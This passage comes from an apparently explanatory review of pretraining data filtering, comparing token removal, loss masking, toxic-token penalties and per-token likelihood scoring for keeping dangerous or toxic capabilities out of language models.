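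The advantage of keeping the harmless part of a page should carry over well. Token filtering makes most sense for documents like a long scientific review with one dangerous section. But the classifier marks text about a subject, and a model might gain a dangerous ability partly from text that no classifier would connect with that ability.

Toxic text raises a different problem, because developers usually want a model to recognise abuse without producing it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suspect that the model trained with token removal had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction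 wouldn't work for abuse, which consists mostly of words a model has seen in other contexts.

Masking seems better suited to toxicity, since it keeps the toxic words in the model's input. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) further trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They masked the loss on every sentence that a fastText classifier scored as toxic or possibly toxic. This model wrote much less toxic text than one trained on the same documents without masking, and its internal representations also distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones better. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve the representations in this way.

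Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the model for predicting toxic tokens, which is close to suppression in *DETER*. This raised the model's perplexity on harmless Reddit text to 17.9, compared with 17.1 for masking. They found the penalty more sensitive to false positives, so they applied it only to sentences that the classifier was almost certain were toxic.

### Likelihood scores, token by token

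Likelihood-based methods score each token, so they are natural candidates for finding harmful passages. When a harmful-text model is paired with a general one, the score is the difference between their log-probabilities for that token. Filters usually average the scores over the whole document, which hides short passages. Suppose the 100 harmful tokens on the 2,000-token page score +0.4 each and the other 1,900 score −0.1. The page's average is −0.075, barely above the −0.1 of a completely harmless page, and ordinary variation between pages would be much larger than that difference. The average over the harmful passage alone is +0.4. A few very hard tokens could similarly produce a high average loss, so Shilov and colleagues checked the loss in their own results token by token and found that it had risen broadly.

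A developer could instead score each page by its highest-scoring stretch of, say, 100 tokens. Longer pages would then have more chances of a false alarm, as they do when split into chunks for Perspective. Much shorter stretches would be too noisy, because one unusual name can shift a token's score by several nats. The start of a harmful passage might also score low, since each token's probability depends only on the words before it. Cohere's phrase score can't locate a passage this way, because it scores an added sentence rather than the page's own tokens.

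Rathi and Radford already had most of what they needed to compare a trained classifier directly with a likelihood ratio. Their classifier includes two language models that read in opposite directions. Fine-tuning a copy of each on medical text would have given a likelihood ratio for every token from both directions, which they could have tested against the same labels as the classifier. They don't report such a test, so it remains unclear whether the trained classifier is better at finding harmful passages.
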